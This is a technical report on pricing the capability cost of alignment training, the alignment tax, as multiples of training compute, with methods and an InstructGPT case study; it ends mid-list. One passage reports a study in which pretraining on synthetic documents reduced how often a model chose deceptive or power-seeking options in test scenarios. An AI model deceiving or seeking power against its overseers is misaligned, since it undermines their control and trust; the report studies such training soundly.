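# The capability costs of alignment training, expressed as multiples of training compute

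## What it means to price alignment in training compute

Alignment training shapes how an AI language model behaves, such as whether it follows instructions, tells the truth and declines to help with a crime. It can also change what the model is able to do. Researchers have measured that side effect many times, but rarely in the same unit. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, reported a fall of at most 4 percentage points in average score across seven benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines the cost as how much less useful a model's answers to harmless questions become. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, led with how often people chose the aligned model's answer over the original model's, which was 85% of the time. A fourth group might report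 a rise of 0.01 in "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether two points on a benchmark is more or less than 0.01 of loss. Comparing two benchmarks is also hard, since five points may be easy to gain on one and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which compares ways of improving finished models. They converted every gain into what they called a common currency, the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. The same method can measure lost capability. If an aligned model performs like an ordinary model that had 95% as much training, then alignment lost the equivalent of 5% of the training compute, whatever the original unit was.

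### How a model is trained, and what RLHF adds

A language model is a mathematical function, and its parameters are the numbers in it that can be adjusted. Pretraining sets most of them. The model receives text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Loss is the average error of these predictions. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues started from, has 175 billion parameters and was pretrained on 300 billion tokens.

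Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. The best-known kind for alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to make InstructGPT in three steps. First, hired labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 such examples. Labellers then ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts with no human involved, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted it so that its answers scored higher with the reward model.

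Training against a reward model might reduce a language model's abilities, because the reward model estimates how much a labeller would like an answer, not whether the language model can still translate French. Ouyang and colleagues found lower scores in translation from French and in reading comprehension. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training, a variant they named PPO-ptx.

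### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For most language models a short formula gives it closely enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain the 6. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again, which makes four more. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, such as the work that depends on the length of the text in view.

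For GPT-3 the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations (calculated here). Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days. At 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations per petaflop/s-day, that is 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which agrees with the formula. The European Commission uses the same approximation in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. A 30% margin need not hide a 5% difference due to alignment training, because the comparison depends on the ratio of compute between two models of the same family, and an error that inflates both estimates by the same proportion cancels out.

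Training compute can serve as a unit for measuring capability costs only because performance rises with compute in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when the compute is used well. Doubling the compute therefore lowers loss by only about 3.4% (calculated here). By the same law, a small rise in loss is equivalent to a much larger percentage cut in compute. A model whose loss is 1% higher performs like one trained with roughly 18% less compute (calculated here).

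*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the exponent varies with the experimental set-up, adds a floor below which loss cannot fall, and treats the law as a local empirical model. Expressing the capability loss from alignment in compute therefore requires a baseline curve, which shows how models of one particular family improve with more training compute when trained without the alignment method under study.

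Benchmark scores follow compute less closely than loss does. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), they can be noisy, differ from test to test and track pretraining loss only weakly. They can still be predicted from compute. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a curve fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error below 3 percentage points. That error is small for a forecast but large for measuring the capability drop Tice and colleagues reported, which was at most 4 points. An estimate of the compute equivalent will usually be rougher if it is based on benchmark scores than if it is based on loss.

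### The alignment tax

The cost of alignment is usually called the alignment tax. A LessWrong reference entry defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned alternative. The entry describes the word "tax" as misleading, because the cost may be developer time, compute or lost performance as well as money. It gives two extremes, no tax, which leaves no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and the maximum tax, at which an aligned system is useless. People generally expect the actual tax to fall between the two, which is why it is worth measuring.

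Jan Leike, one of the two team leads on InstructGPT, split the tax into three in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a drop in some ability compared with the unaligned model.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of doing the alignment: researchers' time, payments to labellers, compute.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned enough to release.

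Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and had shrunk to about three by the time he wrote the essay, because the team could reuse data and code.

This report expresses the performance tax as a multiple of training compute. Of the development tax, it counts only the compute spent on the alignment step itself, which it calls the running cost and gives as a share of pretraining compute. For the largest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the first fine-tuning step and 60 for the PPO-ptx model, which together are 1.8% of GPT-3's 3,640 by our calculation. Davidson and colleagues arrived at 0.31% for the same model by counting tokens. Their count omits the pretraining text that PPO-ptx mixes in, which probably explains part of the gap. The figures from Ouyang and colleagues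 deserve more weight because they are OpenAI's own.

The compute needed for alignment training need not grow in proportion to pretraining compute as models get larger. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on small text classifiers under adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it. The compute needed to push the attackers' success rate below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size, more slowly than pretraining compute. This exponent may not hold for chat assistants.

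### The compute multiple

The central quantity is the compute multiple, m. Take the compute an untreated model needs to match the treated model, and divide it by the compute the treated model used:

m = C(untreated, same performance) / C(treated)

If a treated model trained with 10²³ operations performs like an untreated model trained with 9.5 × 10²², m is 0.95. A multiple below 1 is a penalty. If the treated model instead performs like an untreated model trained with 1.2 × 10²³ operations, m is 1.2, and a multiple above 1 is a dividend. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports a dividend in larger models. A prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better at writing Python code, though it made small models worse.

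For improvements made after pretraining, m is the same thing as Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain, or CEG.

A developer who has accepted a penalty may also want to know the recovery multiple, which is how many times the original compute the treated model would need to match the untreated model's original performance. When m is the same at every scale, the recovery multiple is 1/m, so a penalty of 0.5 means training with twice the compute. When m changes with scale, the recovery multiple differs from 1/m at the original scale. Suppose m is 0.5 at 10²³ operations but has risen to 0.625 by 1.6 × 10²³. The treated model then catches up at 1.6 times the compute, because 1.6 × 0.625 = 1. If m had fallen with scale instead, recovery would take more than twice the compute. Davidson and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in their own measure.

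Compute multiples can also be expressed as time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. At that pace, growth would make up for even a halving of effective compute in about five months. The table gives sample values, all calculated for this report.

| Compute multiple | A run of 10²³ operations performs like | Recovery multiple, if m is constant | Time at 5× a year |
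|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (penalty) | 9.5 × 10²² | 1.05 | 12 days behind |
| 0.80 (penalty) | 8 × 10²² | 1.25 | 7 weeks behind |
| 0.50 (penalty) | 5 × 10²² | 2.00 | 5 months behind |
| 1.20 (dividend) | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.83 | 6 weeks ahead |

The last column counts growth in compute alone. Training methods improve as well, so the real delay in ability would be shorter.

Each multiple is specific to a task. Davidson and colleagues found that Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, improved as much on some tests as it would have with more than 20 times the training compute, but did not improve on others. The effects of alignment methods can be just as uneven, and a single m for "capability" hides that. Some losses can't be sensibly expressed as a multiple. A model that refuses harmless questions is less useful, but it does not resemble a model with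 less training, so no point on the baseline curve corresponds to it.

A multiple also doesn't measure how much alignment the developer achieved. Canale proposes bringing each model to the same safety target before measuring capability cost, either on a fixed set of tests or "as the training compute the drop is worth". This is the right standard, because otherwise a method that barely changes a model's behavior will look efficient. Canale found no earlier paper that directly measures how the effort of reaching a fixed target grows with model size.

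Leike prefers to measure the performance tax as the extra inference compute an aligned model needs to make up its deficit, for example by generating two answers and keeping the better one. This compute is used each time the model runs, so a percentage on this scale is not a percentage of training compute.

### Why developers care about the price

Developers can decline to pay an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption", and that highly capable future systems might then stay unaligned because alignment was too expensive. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a model sold over the internet, because customers can easily switch suppliers. Leike's example is the image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney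 and was used less, though Leike concedes that the products also differed in other ways. According to LessWrong, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses: companies and governments can resolve to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

An alignment tax matters less for systems that don't have to compete for customers. Leike imagines AI systems that do alignment research for their own developer. If that work would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument covers only internal research systems, not the products the developer sells.

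The stakes are highest for training meant to reduce scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Customers may never notice whether a model has had such training, but they will notice if the model is worse at its job. Tice and colleagues tested one candidate method by adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations to the pretraining data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. These documents made up about 1% of all its training text. The model was then given scenarios involving behavior such as deception and power-seeking, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. It chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the untreated model. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Answers to two-option questions are weak evidence about what a model would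 do covertly, but the effect is large.

The added training used about 1% of pretraining compute (calculated here from 5.5 billion tokens added to 550 billion), not counting the generation of the documents. The loss in performance was the "at most 4 percentage points" quoted at the outset. Whether that loss is small depends on how much compute it takes to gain four points on those seven benchmarks. The models in the main comparison are all the same size and were trained on almost the same amount of text, so they don't provide a baseline curve of performance against compute. Converting the loss into compute therefore requires a curve from another family of models.

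## How to convert a reported result into a compute multiple

There are four ways to convert a reported result, such as a four-point drop on a benchmark, into a compute multiple. They differ in the data they need and in how precise they are.

### The procedure

To find the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an enhancement, Davidson and colleagues measure the performance of two models trained with the same compute C, one with the enhancement and one without. They then estimate C′, the compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced model's score. The CEG is C′ divided by C. If the change lowers performance, C′ is smaller than C and the CEG is below 1.

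For an alignment method, the steps become:

1. Identify the untreated baseline, a model that differs from the treated one only in the alignment training. If the treated model also had a better prompt or extra practice at mathematics, the multiple will include the effect of that too. Where a paper offers several baselines, Davidson and colleagues take the strongest, which gives the lowest multiple.
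2. Find a baseline curve for the same family of models and the same metric. Models of one family share an architecture, training data and a training method. Davidson and colleagues had to compare different families for two of their 13 estimates, and they trust those two less.
3. Locate the treated model on the curve, by reading off the compute at which an untreated model would get the same score.
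4. Divide that compute by the compute the treated model used.

Step 4 counts only pretraining compute and keeps the compute used by the alignment step separate, as Davidson and colleagues' method does. Including it would usually change m little. If the alignment step used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining, as it did for InstructGPT, an m of 0.95 would fall to 0.93 (calculated here).

The difficult steps are the second and third. The table shows four ways of doing them.

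| Method | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching loss on a fitted curve | Loss of the treated model, and of untreated models at three or more levels of compute | An estimate, fairly precise within the range of the data |
| Log-linear interpolation | Benchmark scores of the treated model and of untreated models at two levels of compute | A rough estimate |
| Bounding | A treated model that beats a larger untreated one, or loses to a smaller one | A minimum or a maximum |
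| Matching an earlier checkpoint | Scores of the baseline at several points during its own training | An estimate for penalties only, usually too close to 1 |

### Matching loss on a fitted curve

Loss changes smoothly with compute, so it gives the best conversions. Researchers train untreated models at several levels of compute, measure the loss of each, and fit a curve through the results. The simplest curve is a pure power law:

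L = a × C^(−b)

The fit supplies the constants a and b. When we compare two models on the same curve, a cancels out, and the compute multiple depends only on the ratio of their losses:

m = (L_treated / L_baseline)^(−1/b)

Suppose alignment training raises a model's loss from 2.00 to 2.01 and the exponent b is 0.05. The loss has risen by a factor of 1.005, so the compute multiple m is 1.005^(−20), or about 0.905. This 0.5% rise in loss is equivalent to losing almost 10% of the training compute.

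A pure power law can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that enough compute would bring the loss to zero. No model can predict every word of a text it has not seen. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore added a floor. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the losses:

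L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. If a developer always splits the compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the last two terms shrink as the same power of compute, αβ/(α + β). The formula then reduces to a power law on top of a floor, L = L₀ + a × C^(−b). *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses this shorter form and calls the part above the floor the reducible loss. Only the reducible loss responds to compute, so the multiple becomes:

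m = ((L_treated − L₀) / (L_baseline − L₀))^(−1/b)

If 1.7 of the loss is irreducible and the exponent on the rest is 0.15, the same rise from 2.00 to 2.01 increases the reducible loss from 0.30 to 0.31, or by 3.3%, and m = 1.033^(−6.67), or about 0.80. The assumed floor and exponent are close to those in Hoffmann and colleagues' published fit, which has a floor of 1.69 and exponents α and β of 0.34 and 0.28.

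So the same measurement gives a penalty of 10% on one curve and 20% on the other, because the curves have different slopes at a loss of 2.00. Doubling the compute would lower the loss by 0.068 on the pure power law but by only 0.030 on the curve with a floor, so a rise of 0.01 is equivalent to losing a larger share of the compute on the curve with a floor (all calculated here). In general, the flatter the baseline curve, the further a given change in performance moves m away from 1.

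The floor is hard to estimate because no one can train a model that reaches it. If the exponent stays at 0.15, a floor of 1.6 gives an m of 0.85 in this example and a floor of 1.8 gives 0.72 (calculated here). Even the best-known estimate, by Hoffmann and colleagues, had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the published formula did not fit it. The fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants enough to bias the predictions. Their stated margins of error were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs, whereas the original team probably did fewer than 500.

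Some of this uncertainty matters little if the conversion stays within the range of the data. Two curves that pass close to the same measurements will have similar slopes there, whatever their floors, and so will give similar multiples. Outside that range, the curves can separate quickly. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, fitted a curve to each by the standard method, and then searched for other curves that fitted at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, where equally good curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports the same pattern for Hoffmann and colleagues' own formula. The formula matched their runs well when fitted to all of them, but when it was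 fitted only to the lower-compute runs, its predictions for the higher-compute runs got worse as the gap in compute grew.

Penalties are easier to measure than dividends. An alignment-trained model with a penalty performs like a baseline trained with less compute, and researchers can often train that baseline. If the largest model in a study has a dividend, the matching baseline would need more compute than any the researchers trained, so they have to extrapolate the baseline curve.

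Published studies of data filtering use two versions of loss matching. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, fitted a pure power law to four baseline models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, drew straight lines between neighbouring baseline models on logarithmic axes. Joining the points requires no assumption about the loss floor, but an unlucky training run distorts the line on both sides of it.

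The losses must also be measured on the same text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) plotted scores on a question-answering test against loss for models pretrained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. Which collection looked better depended on whether the loss was measured on web text or on code. A filtering study that measured each model's loss on its own training mixture would have the same problem.

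Loss matching works better for changes to pretraining than for RLHF. After RLHF, a model is no longer optimized to predict ordinary web text, so its loss on that text may rise even if it has lost no capabilities. Benchmark scores are usually better evidence for RLHF, although they are harder to convert.

### Log-linear interpolation between two model sizes

Many papers report benchmark scores for just two or three sizes of untreated model. The usual assumption is then that the score rises by the same number of points each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. On a graph with compute on a logarithmic axis, this makes the baseline curve a straight line, and two models are enough to draw it. If the smaller baseline used compute C₁ and scored P₁, and the larger used C₂ and scored P₂, then:

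m = (C₂ / C₁)^((P_treated − P_baseline) / (P₂ − P₁))

P_baseline is the score of the treated model's untreated counterpart. The exponent is the change in score caused by the treatment, divided by the gap between the two baselines.

Suppose 100 times more compute raises a benchmark score by 10 points, and alignment training lowers it by one point. Then m = 100^(−1/10), or about 0.63, which is equivalent to losing 37% of the compute. If the same 100-fold increase raises the score by only 5 points, m = 100^(−1/5), or about 0.40, which is equivalent to losing 60%. A four-point drop would give 0.16 and 0.025 respectively. A drop of a point or two that a paper calls negligible can therefore be equivalent to losing a large share of the compute.

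Davidson and colleagues used this method for a technique that improved a "verifier", a model that picks the best of many proposed solutions to a mathematics problem. The technique trained the verifier on human judgements of each reasoning step, rather than only on whether the final answer was right. This raised the score by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times more pretraining compute and the ordinary verifier scored 72%, while the smaller one scored 52%. So 200 times the compute added 20 points, and the 8-point gain was equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

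That calculation stays between the two baselines, but another of Davidson and colleagues' estimates extrapolates well beyond them. A program called LATS, which lets a language model search through possible courses of action, scored 39 points higher on a question-answering test than an earlier program. GPT-4 had scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the test, with an estimated 10 times the compute. The formula gives 10^(39/15), or about 400. But the gain is 2.6 times the gap between the baselines, so the result depends on the line staying straight far beyond the only two points on it. Davidson and colleagues call the figure very uncertain.

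The line can't stay straight forever, because no score can exceed 100%, and many benchmarks don't produce a straight line even at lower scores. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the experiment. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave a clean trend with one group of models and an irregular one with another.

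*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* gives a more optimistic view of benchmarks, citing evidence that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers control how the models are trained. This is compatible with the findings of Lourie and colleagues, who also find predictable tasks and mainly object to assuming that a given task is predictable. Researchers can't check that assumption with only two baseline models. A third would at least show whether the line is roughly straight, and Davidson and colleagues require three before they fit a curve.

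Random error matters more here than in loss matching. A model that answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.4 points (calculated here), larger than many reported drops. Testing both models on the same questions reduces the error in the difference between them but does not remove it. In the example where 100 times the compute adds 10 points, a measured drop of one point, plus or minus one, is consistent with any m from 0.40 to 1. An average over several benchmarks is usually steadier, provided the baseline curve uses the same average.

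### Bounding by a larger untreated model

Sometimes a small treated model beats a larger untreated one. No curve is needed in that case. If performance rises with compute, an untreated model would need more compute than the larger one had in order to match the treated model, so:

m > C(larger untreated model) / C(treated model)

Davidson and colleagues applied this rule to AlphaCode, a system that writes programs to solve competition problems. A version with about 300 million parameters and six added techniques solved 7.5% of the problems, while a version with about 1 billion parameters and none of the techniques solved 6.7%. The larger version used about 6.5 times as much compute, so the techniques together were worth more than a sixfold increase in compute. The gap in scores is small, but chance probably doesn't explain it, because the smaller version also scored higher when both generated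 10, 100 or 1,000 times as many candidate solutions.

The same reasoning gives a maximum when a treated model loses to a smaller untreated one:

m < C(smaller untreated model) / C(treated model)

Suppose a treated model with 7 billion parameters scores below an untreated model with 3 billion. If both trained on the same number of tokens, m is below 3/7, or 0.43. If each trained on tokens in proportion to its size, the smaller model used (3/7)² of the larger model's compute, and m is below 0.18. We therefore can't calculate the limit from a paper that reports parameter counts but omits the number of training tokens.

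A lower bound doesn't show how far away the true value is, so "above 130" could mean 131 or 10,000. When Davidson and colleagues find several valid pairs of models on one benchmark, they keep the pair with the highest ratio, which makes sense because the highest minimum is the most informative. But if the scores are noisy, the highest ratio is also the most likely to be partly due to luck. When the treated model falls just short of the larger one, they use the ratio as a rough estimate instead of a minimum.

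A paper may support only a bound on a penalty. If the treated 7-billion-parameter model had scored between the two untreated models, with all three trained on the same number of tokens, m would be between 0.43 and 1. Interpolation would give a single number, but it would require assuming a straight line between the two untreated models' scores.

### Matching an earlier checkpoint

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while it is training. If the finished treated model performs like a checkpoint of the untreated model, the multiple is the share of training that the untreated model had completed:

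m = tokens seen by the matching checkpoint / tokens seen by the treated model

Here the two models are the same size, so their training compute is proportional to the number of tokens they were trained on. If the baseline reached the treated model's final score after 80 billion of its 100 billion tokens, m is 0.80. The method needs only one baseline run and works with either loss or benchmark scores. It can't measure a dividend unless someone continues training the baseline, because the original run has no checkpoint better than its final result.

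The main problem is the learning rate, which sets how far the training program adjusts the parameters after each batch of text. Most developers lower it gradually during training, often on a cosine schedule, which typically ends at 10% of the maximum. Much of the improvement in loss comes as the rate falls. A checkpoint from the middle of training still has a high learning rate, so it performs worse than a model whose schedule was planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this effect distorted Kaplan and colleagues' earlier results on scaling laws. Checkpoints from long schedules made training on less text look less effective than it was, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text.

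Weak intermediate checkpoints make the penalty look too small. If the treated model matches the baseline's checkpoint at 80 billion tokens, it would do worse than a baseline whose learning-rate schedule was planned for 80 billion. Its true match might be a run planned for 70 billion, which would make m 0.70 instead of 0.80. The error shrinks towards the end of training, where the learning rate is already low. The best result that Hoffmann and colleagues found for each level of compute, across all their training runs, came from the last 15% of a run.

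*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) describes a schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of training and lowers it only in a short final phase, the cooldown. Researchers can run a cooldown from any checkpoint in the constant phase to get a finished model for that training length without starting again. For a model with 210 million parameters, a cooldown over the last 20% of training matched the best cosine schedule. For one with 1 billion parameters, the average benchmark scores were 46.2 with a cooldown and 46.3 with a cosine schedule. The tokens used in the cooldown count towards the compute. Averaging the parameters over a stretch of training takes less compute than a cooldown, but although it improved the checkpoints, they did not perform as well as they did with a cooldown.

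Checkpoint matching also introduces a smaller error in the same direction. It compares the treated model with a less-trained model of the same size, but a smaller model might have reached the same score with even less compute. For both reasons, a multiple from this method is best read as a maximum.

### When the baseline curve misleads

All of these methods assume that the baseline curve accurately shows how capability improves with compute. Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why it may not.

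The baseline models may not have been trained compute-optimally, meaning with the mix of parameters and tokens that gets the best performance from the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, which used the same compute to train four times as many parameters on far less text. The GPT-3 models did not follow this rule. They all trained on 300 billion tokens, which is only 1.7 tokens per parameter for the largest model but about 230 for the one with 1.3 billion parameters (calculated here).

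The direction of the error depends on which model was trained inefficiently. If the large baseline had too little text for its size, it scores lower than it could have with the same compute, so the curve looks too flat and the multiples are too far from 1. If the small baseline had more text than was efficient, it used more compute than its score required, so the multiples are too close to 1. In a family like GPT-3, both errors occur and partly cancel.

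Davidson and colleagues found signs of such an error in their own work. They first used Google's PaLM models to estimate the value of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. The largest PaLM had too little training for its size, and the CEG was about 9 on several tests. When they repeated the estimate with models that probably had a better balance of size and training, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests out of eight. The new tests also involved less mathematics, where step-by-step reasoning helps most, so PaLM's lack of training explains only part of the difference.

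On the eighth test, a set of algebra problems called Aqua, step-by-step reasoning improved the larger model's score by more than 10 points. But without step-by-step reasoning, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the baseline curve sloped downwards and the formula gave 0.05, which would normally mean a penalty of 95%. Davidson and colleagues call that estimate meaningless.

A curve that rises only slightly is more misleading, because the result has the right sign and may look impressive. In an extreme case, a straight-line fit gave a CEG of 1,200,000 on a mathematics benchmark for Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific text, when its final answer was also chosen by a vote among many attempts. Davidson and colleagues regard some of the estimates from this fit as implausibly high. A nearly flat curve would exaggerate a penalty just as much. A multiple very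 far from 1 may therefore mean that the treatment had a large effect, or only that compute has little effect on that score.

Selective reporting can also bias the estimate. Researchers may choose the tests that make their method look best, and they are more likely to include larger baseline models when the comparison is flattering. Davidson and colleagues studied improvements, so they expect these choices to inflate their figures. A team that wants others to adopt its alignment training method probably has the opposite incentive, to emphasise benchmarks on which the score barely moved, so published penalties may be too small.

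As with the recovery multiple, the direction of the comparison matters when the effect changes with scale. Davidson and colleagues ask how much more compute an ordinary model would need to match an enhanced one. They could also have asked how much less compute an enhanced model would need to match an ordinary one. Papers don't always make clear which they mean.

Because of these problems, Davidson and colleagues put little weight on any single estimate and more on the general pattern across many. An individual multiple deserves more confidence if it is based on loss, uses a single well-trained model family, and relies on a baseline curve that rises clearly around the point of comparison.

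### Translating the figures that papers report

Some papers do the conversion themselves but express the result differently. The table restates the common forms as m.

| Reported as | Meaning | m |
|---|---|---|
| "5% compute penalty" (Shilov and colleagues) | An untreated model needs 5% less compute for the same loss | 0.95 |
| "99% penalty" (same paper) | It needs 99% less | 0.01 |
| "−10%" penalty (same paper) | It needs 10% more | 1.10 |
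| "7000× compute slowdown" (Rathi and Radford) | It needs 1/7,000 of the compute | 0.00014 |
| "CEG > 130" (Davidson and colleagues) | It needs more than 130 times the compute | Above 130 |
| Same loss as the baseline at 80% of training | A less-trained baseline does equally well | 0.80 at most |
| Needs twice the compute to catch up | A recovery multiple of 2 | 0.50, if m is constant |

Percentages are ambiguous when the effect is large. A "50% penalty" gives an m of 0.50 if the untreated model needs half the compute of the treated one, but 0.67 if the treated model needs 50% more than the untreated one. When m is near 1, the difference is small. Shilov and colleagues give their method's penalty to general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in another, and describe the 6% as a slowdown in training. Under either reading, m is about 0.94 or 0.95.

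Rathi and Radford define "slowdown" as the baseline's compute divided by the filtered model's compute at equal loss, which is exactly m, but they report its reciprocal. Readers could take the caption of their main graph to mean that a filtered model would catch up with the baseline if it had 7,000 times the compute. But they also found that filtering has a stronger effect in larger models, and if that trend continued, the filtered model would need more than 7,000 times the compute.

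When a method is compared with a checkpoint, a change of baseline is easy to miss. Shilov and colleagues write that their method did about as well as a model at 80% of training, but that model was trained on filtered data. The figure therefore gives a compute multiple relative to filtering, not to an untreated model.

### What a paper must report

A conversion is possible only if a paper, or another source on the same models, gives the following:

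- scores for the treated model and its untreated counterpart on the same test, with the same prompts and the same number of solved examples
- scores on that test for at least one untreated model of the same family with different compute, and preferably for three or more, or else scores for the baseline's earlier checkpoints
- the number of parameters and training tokens for every model in the comparison
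- for loss, the text used to measure it, and the constants of any fitted curve without heavy rounding
- for checkpoints, the learning-rate schedule
- the number of test questions or the variation between repeated runs, so that readers can tell a real drop from chance

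## InstructGPT: a small model preferred to one a hundred times larger

InstructGPT has the highest compute multiple in the summary of Davidson and colleagues' survey. People preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that the gain in instruction-following is equivalent to increasing training compute more than 3,900 times. A multiple above about 130 follows directly from the published results, but the figure of 3,900 depends on an untested assumption. Both numbers measure whether a model does what a customer asks more than what it is able to do.

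### The experiment

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, each starting from a GPT-3 model of the same size. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The team chose these contractors using a screening test that checked, among other things, whether they recognised sensitive content and ranked outputs as the researchers did. Pairs of contractors agreed on the better output about 73% of the time, so the preferences are informative but noisy.

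Customers of OpenAI's API, the paid service through which programmers send text to its models, typed most of the prompts into a web page that ran an earlier version of InstructGPT. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts the team had not used in training.

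All three sizes learned first by imitating the written answers and then by RLHF. The reward model always had 6 billion parameters, so the smallest InstructGPT learned from the scores of a model more than four times its size.

The team measured how often labellers preferred each model's output to that of a fixed reference, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after the imitation step alone. GPT-3 did worst. It did better with a few-shot prompt, a prefix of worked examples that nudges it into following instructions. Imitation training improved on the prompt, and RLHF improved on imitation. By this measure, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In direct comparisons between some of the largest models, labellers chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of cases (±3 points) and over few-shot GPT-3 in 71% (±4 points).

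### From a preference to a multiple above 130

A small treated model beat a larger untreated one, so the bounding method gives a minimum for m. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists the same 300 billion training tokens for every size, so the minimum is the ratio of parameters, 175/1.3, or about 135. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³ and 2.38 × 10²¹ training operations for the two sizes, a ratio of 132 (calculated here). The difference comes from rounding the parameter count to 1.3 billion.

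Leike writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that labellers also significantly preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, which is a stronger baseline than GPT-3 alone. So m is above 132 with or without the prompt.

The better-known figure of 85% can't be converted this way. It compares two models of the same size, 175 billion parameters, and there was no larger GPT-3 without alignment training to compare with the preferred model.

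OpenAI trained the largest GPT-3 on too little text for its size, and correcting for this lowers the bound. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with a better balance of size and training text could match the loss of the largest GPT-3 with about a third of the compute, and that of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 with about 85%. This reduces the gap from 132 to roughly 50 (calculated here). The estimate is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to other models and other text, but it shows that part of the gap is due to how OpenAI trained GPT-3.

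### Where the figure of 3,900 comes from

Davidson and colleagues took three comparisons from the published graph of win rates:

- Adding the few-shot prompt improved GPT-3 more than making it 130 times larger did.
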